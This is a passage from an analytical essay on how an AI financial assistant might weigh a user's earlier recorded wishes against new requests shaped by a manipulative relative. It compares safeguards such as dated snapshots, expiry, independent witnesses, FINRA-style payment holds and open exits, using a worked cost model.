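| Miss T | A signed refusal of blood | Who had been alone with her before each refusal, and what the doctor had told her |
| Ms Thorne | Two signed agreements, each made after legal advice | What she would lose if she refused to sign |
| The woman who left her faith | A signed refusal that she had never cancelled | Her engagement and her absence from Witness meetings |

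An assistant that read only the documents would probably have enforced all of them. To learn the circumstances behind them, it would need people who knew the person and had no reason to mislead it. Miss T's father and boyfriend went to court for her, and nurses could say when her mother had been with her. Ms Thorne saw her solicitor while Mr Kennedy waited outside in the car. If Rosa's nephew sits beside her while she talks to her assistant, it may not know he is there.

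Judges can also question a witness again. In Miss T's case, a doctor told the trial judge by telephone late at night that she hadn't been fully rational when she refused blood. The judge allowed a transfusion as a temporary measure. Less than two days later, the doctor testified that Miss T had been capable of understanding and signing a refusal, and the judge changed his finding about her capacity. An assistant that received only the first account would have had no reason to doubt it.

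Doctors can examine the patient in person and, if her illness comes and goes, compare her condition with earlier episodes. They can also ask her about the directive once she has recovered. Manipulation has no comparable set of symptoms, and a manipulator who stays close to his target may never give her time to recover and be asked.

These checks are slow and reach few people. Ms Thorne began her case in April 2012 and won in November 2017, after three courts had considered it and Mr Kennedy had died. An assistant may have only minutes to decide on a payment. It might hold years of messages that a court would struggle to reconstruct, but it wouldn't have heard what Miss T's mother said at her bedside. The judges didn't hear it either, but they knew that the mother had been there and had chosen not to tell them what she said.

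## Safeguards for the anchor and what each one costs

An assistant can't make the inquiries a court can, but its designers can limit the harm a bad anchor does. They can set rules for when the assistant records a preference, who else takes part, who may cite the preference, and how far it can restrict the principal. A manipulator who knows these rules will look for ways around them.

No published experiment appears to have tested such rules in an assistant that defers to earlier preferences. The closest evidence comes from brokerage firms, which may hold suspicious payments by older clients.

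### Dated snapshots and expiry dates

The assistant could take a snapshot of Rosa's wishes every six months and keep them all. If her nephew moved in last winter, the snapshot from the summer before predates his stay, and any difference between it and the next one gives the assistant a reason to ask her what happened. If nobody can alter the old snapshots from her phone, they also make tampering easier to spot, because a forged entry will differ from the rest.

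However, more snapshots give the nephew more remarks to choose from when he quotes Rosa. When snapshots conflict, the assistant could ask her rather than let anyone else choose between them. But if he has been influencing her throughout, the snapshots will all agree, and the record will look more convincing than a single entry would.

An expiry date limits how long a bad anchor can last, whichever exploit produced it. If the anchor lapses after a year unless Rosa reaffirms it, the March rule can bind her for at most a year at a time. But a good anchor lapses on the same schedule, so a manipulator who arrives at a random moment waits only six months on average for it to expire. Halving the interval would free Rosa from bad rules sooner, but it would also halve the manipulator's wait.

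Designers also have to decide what happens to the anchor if she doesn't answer the reminder. If the anchor lapses, the nephew can end it by dismissing the reminder on her phone. If it renews automatically, she may stay bound by a rule she no longer wants because she never got round to cancelling it. A compromise would be to weaken the anchor, so that the assistant still reminds her of the earlier wish but no longer delays anything.

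Reaffirmation works best in private and on a date nobody can predict. Privacy helps if Rosa is afraid of her nephew, but not if he has persuaded her. He can also coach her ("if it asks about the money, say you're happy with how things are"), and each reaffirmation then gives him a more recent statement to rely on. An unexpected question on the screen could endanger someone whose partner reads her phone, so she should be able to turn such questions off.

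### A witness who gains nothing

Before accepting a rule that will restrict Rosa later, the assistant could require her to discuss it with someone who gains nothing from it. Scholten and colleagues similarly suggest that a relative the patient trusts, or a neutral party such as a peer support worker, should help draft self-binding directives. In March, such a person could have questioned the terms that favoured Rosa's nephew.

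A witness can also make tampering harder. The nephew can approve a forged entry on Rosa's phone, but he would find it much harder to impersonate her to somebody who knows her.

Few people have nothing to gain from Rosa's decisions, though. Her daughters will inherit whatever she doesn't spend, so they have a reason to oppose the flat as well as the loan. A solicitor has no such interest, but the nephew might choose the solicitor, drive Rosa to the appointment and tell the solicitor that she has become forgetful. He could also win over an honest witness slowly, as he won over Rosa. A person whom a manipulator has cut off from her friends may have nobody to name as a witness.

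Giving the witness little power helps protect Rosa. If the witness can question and warn her but can't approve or refuse her payments, the nephew gains less by controlling the witness.

### Who may cite the record and who benefits

When the nephew told the assistant that the flat wasn't what Rosa wanted when she was thinking clearly, he was invoking her record against her. The assistant could refuse to act on such a message unless Rosa sent it. That would block his message, but he could still type it on her phone or persuade her to say it herself.

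Taken literally, this rule would also disable the defence, because Rosa won't cite her January wishes against her nephew once she is under his influence. So the assistant must be able to apply conditions Rosa set in advance, such as her check on transfers above $5,000, without waiting for her to ask.

The assistant can't rely on Rosa to raise the alarm either. According to AARP (2022), an American organisation for older people, 87.5% of older adults do not report it when someone they trust victimises them, often out of embarrassment or fear of retaliation. An assistant that ignored relatives altogether would lose observations like that of the Dutch patient's sister, who noticed a relapse that the staff had missed. It could accept facts from relatives that it can check, such as a fraud warning about a payee, but ignore their opinions about which of Rosa's wishes is the real one.

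The assistant could also ask who benefits if it enforces the earlier wish. Asking this would reveal the nephew's interest in two cases, because the March rule gives him control and blocking the flat leaves money for him to borrow. But with the $60,000 loan, enforcing the January wish protects Rosa, and the nephew benefits if the assistant drops it.

But enforcing her January wish also benefits her daughters, who did nothing wrong, so a benefit to someone else isn't enough to disqualify an anchor. A manipulator can also hide his interest behind a company or a friend's bank account. Some manipulators want control more than money, and we would miss them if we only checked who gets paid. Knowing who benefits is more useful for deciding whose word to discount than for deciding what Rosa wants.

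### What brokerage firms have learned about delays

An earlier wish could delay an action without forbidding it. This limits the damage from all four exploits, because Rosa can still do what she wants after the delay, even if the anchor is captured, harmful, forged or out of date. But a manipulator who keeps her persuaded for longer than the delay will get his money.

American brokerage firms already use a delay of this kind. *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), from the industry regulator FINRA, describes the two rules FINRA relies on. One of these, Rule 4512, requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. The firm can discuss its worries with this person, who has no authority over the account.

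Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a client aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Exploitation includes gaining control of the client's money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence", according to Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA's Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The rule could therefore cover the nephew even if he never lied to Rosa.

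The first hold lasts 15 to 25 business days. A firm that has reported the matter to a state authority or a court can add 30 more, for a maximum of 55 (eleven weeks), unless the authority asks for longer. Within two business days the firm must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, except anyone it reasonably believes is involved. If it restricts the whole account, it must still allow legitimate payments such as regular bills.

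The limits may soon change. In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a maximum of 145 business days (29 weeks) and a new "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any age. FINRA still listed the request as pending on 12 October. The speed bump is meant to give the firm time to talk to the customer away from the suspected fraudster. It is the closest existing proposal to an anchor that triggers only questions and short delays.

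Some evidence suggests that such powers work. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) studied similar state laws, which let brokers and investment advisers contact a trusted person and delay payments. Thirty states had adopted these laws by 2020, at different times, which allowed a comparison between changes in states that had adopted them and changes elsewhere. Firms' reports of elder financial abuse fell, and so did financial crimes against older people in police data. The police data matter because firms might have filed fewer reports only because they cleared up false alarms with a phone call.

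Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* puts the fall in reports at 15% of the average level. In Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases*, Umar stressed that the results are relative, so reports may have risen in the adopting states too, but more slowly. Socially isolated people benefited most, and customer complaints against advisers did not increase. But complaints don't capture every wrongful hold, because some customers will put up with one or move their money without complaining.

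Much of the effect probably comes from the trusted contact. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that firms resolve nine in ten cases by calling that person, and that the power to hold money is a last resort or a deterrent. The study can't separate the effects of the two powers. It also provides little evidence about anchors, because a firm acts on signs of exploitation, whether or not a request conflicts with something the client said earlier.

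The firms' experience also shows how the safeguards fail. Only 42% of investors surveyed in 2024 said they had named a trusted contact, and most of the others didn't remember anyone asking them to. The contact may also be the culprit. In a sample of 1,051 cases that Carlin and colleagues cite, 36% involved a family member. Losses in that sample averaged $50,200 when the victim knew the perpetrator and $17,000 when the perpetrator was a stranger. The exception for people involved in the exploitation helps only if the firm already suspects them.

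Delays also tend to grow. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, which is one reason FINRA wants longer holds. According to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, the association objected that 145 days would be excessive in many cases and suggested partial holds or closer monitoring. California's governor vetoed even a compulsory three-day hold, arguing that it could delay legitimate transactions and undermine older people's independence, according to Financial Planning's *As elder fraud explodes, banks beat back duty to call cops*. FINRA accepts that holds can deprive customers of opportunities and autonomy, but says it cannot estimate the size of these losses.

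### Keeping the exits open

Even a five-day delay can trap someone who is escaping. If Rosa needs to leave the house by Wednesday, money that arrives the following Monday comes too late. An anchor should therefore never block or delay leaving, seeking help or contacting other people. The Scientology release and the NXIVM collateral were dangerous largely because they made these actions harder.

Rosa could always phone anyone, see a doctor or lawyer, cancel another person's access to her accounts and spend a modest sum without explanation. The assistant also shouldn't tell her nephew that she has done any of this. It could still delay a request to give someone new access, since a person in danger seldom needs that urgently.

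The obvious way to exploit this safeguard is to present a harmful payment as an escape. A swindler might tell Rosa that her daughters want to put her in a home and that she must send him $60,000 for somewhere safe to live. A cap on the free sum limits this, but it has to apply to the month's total rather than to each payment. Otherwise, the nephew could collect $60,000 in twelve payments of $5,000.

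The table sets the seven rules against the four exploits:

| Safeguard | Influence before recording | Harmful commitment | Tampering | Invocation | Counter-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several dated snapshots | Helps if one predates the influence | Little help | Helps if nobody can alter old ones | Worse, because there is more to quote | Influence her through all of them |
| Expiry, with private reaffirmation | Limits how long it lasts | Limits how long it lasts | Limits how long it lasts | Removes old wishes | Wait, or coach her before renewal |
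| Witness who gains nothing | Helps if the witness knew her before | Strong help | Helps if the witness confirms entries | Helps with interpretation | Choose or win over the witness |
| Only the principal may invoke | No help | No help | No help | Blocks outsiders | Use her phone, or persuade her to do it |
| Ask who benefits | Some help | Strong help if the terms favour him | Some help | Some help | Hide the benefit |
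| Delay but never forbid | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Outlast the delay |
| Never block the exits | Keeps a way out | Keeps a way out | Keeps a way out | Keeps a way out | Call a harmful payment an escape |

### Rosa's case under the same rules

Suppose Rosa's assistant combines several of these safeguards. She can spend up to $5,000 a month freely. If a larger payment conflicts with her recorded wishes, the assistant holds it for five business days and asks her in private what has changed. It also tells her solicitor, who can talk to her but can't veto anything. The assistant ignores other people's opinions about what she really wants, and after the five days she decides whether to make the payment.

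In the first run, the nephew has manipulated Rosa, and on Monday she asks the assistant to send him $60,000. The assistant reminds her of what she said in January. She answers that his business is sound and that family comes first, which is what he told her. On Wednesday the solicitor phones and asks what happens if he can't repay her. She may then begin to doubt him or ring a daughter. But if he spends the week reassuring her, she confirms the payment the following Monday and the assistant sends the money.

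In the second run, nobody has manipulated her, and she asks for $40,000 to buy the flat. The assistant holds this payment too, because it conflicts with a literal reading of her record. She explains that she can't manage the stairs any more. Her nephew sends his warning about her friend, but the assistant doesn't extend the hold. The payment goes through the following Monday, unless another buyer has taken the flat by then.

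The assistant treats both requests alike and never works out which Rosa it is dealing with. It relies on the wait to change the outcome of the first request more often than the second. When the wait fails to stop the loan, Rosa loses her savings, her daughters lose what she meant to leave them, and the nephew gains. When the wait makes her lose the flat, Rosa bears nearly all the loss. The nephew loses nothing from either error, so he has little reason to stop trying.

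Changing the rules to prevent one of these losses mostly makes another more likely. If the solicitor could end a hold early, Rosa might keep the flat, but a solicitor whom the nephew had won over could release the $60,000 on the first day. Raising the free sum to $10,000 would help her if she had to get away from him quickly, but it would also let him take twice as much each month while she still trusted him.

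### Three policies compared

When a request conflicts with an earlier preference, designers have three broad options: the assistant can follow the request, follow the anchor, or treat the anchor only as a reason to ask questions and delay briefly.

Let *p* be the share of these reversals that are captures, *L* the loss when a capture succeeds, *r* the cost to someone whose genuine change the assistant refuses, *d* the cost to her of a delay, and *s* the share of captures that the delay stops. If the anchor is sound, the average cost per reversal is *pL* under the present instruction, (1 − *p*)*r* under the anchor, and

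$$p(1-s)L + (1-p)d$$

under the delay. For illustration, take a loss of $60,000 from a capture, $10,000 from a refusal and $200 from a delay, and suppose the delay stops half the captures. For every 100 reversals, the costs are:

| Policy | 5 captures | 30 captures |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the present instruction | $300,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Follow the anchor | $950,000 | $700,000 |
| Questions and a short delay | $169,000 | $914,000 |

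With these figures, the delay does better than following the present instruction once captures exceed about 0.7% of reversals, and following the anchor becomes the best policy once they exceed about 25%. The delay's advantage depends on how many captures it stops. If manipulators learn to outlast it and it stops only one capture in ten, it costs $289,000 in the first column, barely less than following the present instruction.

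The amounts are invented, and they leave out how it feels to be overruled by one's own assistant, which some people would consider the biggest drawback. They also depend on the anchor being sound. If the nephew shaped or forged the record, Rosa is freeing herself from him by reversing it. An assistant that follows her present instruction lets her do that at once, one that applies the delay holds her up for a week, and one that follows the anchor keeps her under his control.

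Following Rosa's current instruction is also simple and treats her as an adult, and nobody can exploit a record of her earlier preferences if the assistant doesn't defer to it. But a manipulator then has to persuade her only once, for as long as it takes to send a payment.

Following the anchor protects best against a manipulator who arrives later, but it can lock in whatever the user believed at the start. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot that keeps serving a user's original preferences may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would have come to question on his own.

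Schrage proposes a version of the middle policy in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a recent working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Schrage imagines a finance chief who tells an AI agent to flag any supplier renewal that costs over 5% more, and then at 11pm orders it to approve one anyway. The agent records the conflict and, rather than comply or refuse, asks what has changed in at least one of these: an assumption, a success criterion, a constraint or a trade-off. If nothing has changed, it says so. Schrage would reserve this for consequential conflicts, partly because constant deliberation could weaken people's agency too.

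Rosa could easily answer that question about the flat, because the stairs are a new constraint. But after a winter with her nephew, she could also answer it about the loan by saying she now knows his business is sound. For Schrage, the authority of the earlier instructions also depends on how the person wrote them, including whether the person reflected and was free of immediate temptation. Rosa dictated the March rule on a calm afternoon, so it might well pass that test. Schrage offers a design and some predictions but no trial, and the design addresses a conflict within one person more than an attack by someone else.

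For an ordinary user, whose reversals are mostly genuine, questions and short delays look like the best of the three policies, as long as the user still has a way out. The case for refusal is stronger when captures are common and the losses are permanent, as with large transfers to someone the person has just met. Even then, a refusal would need conditions like those Dutch law sets for self-binding directives, including an independent check at the time the person agrees to the refusal and an end date.
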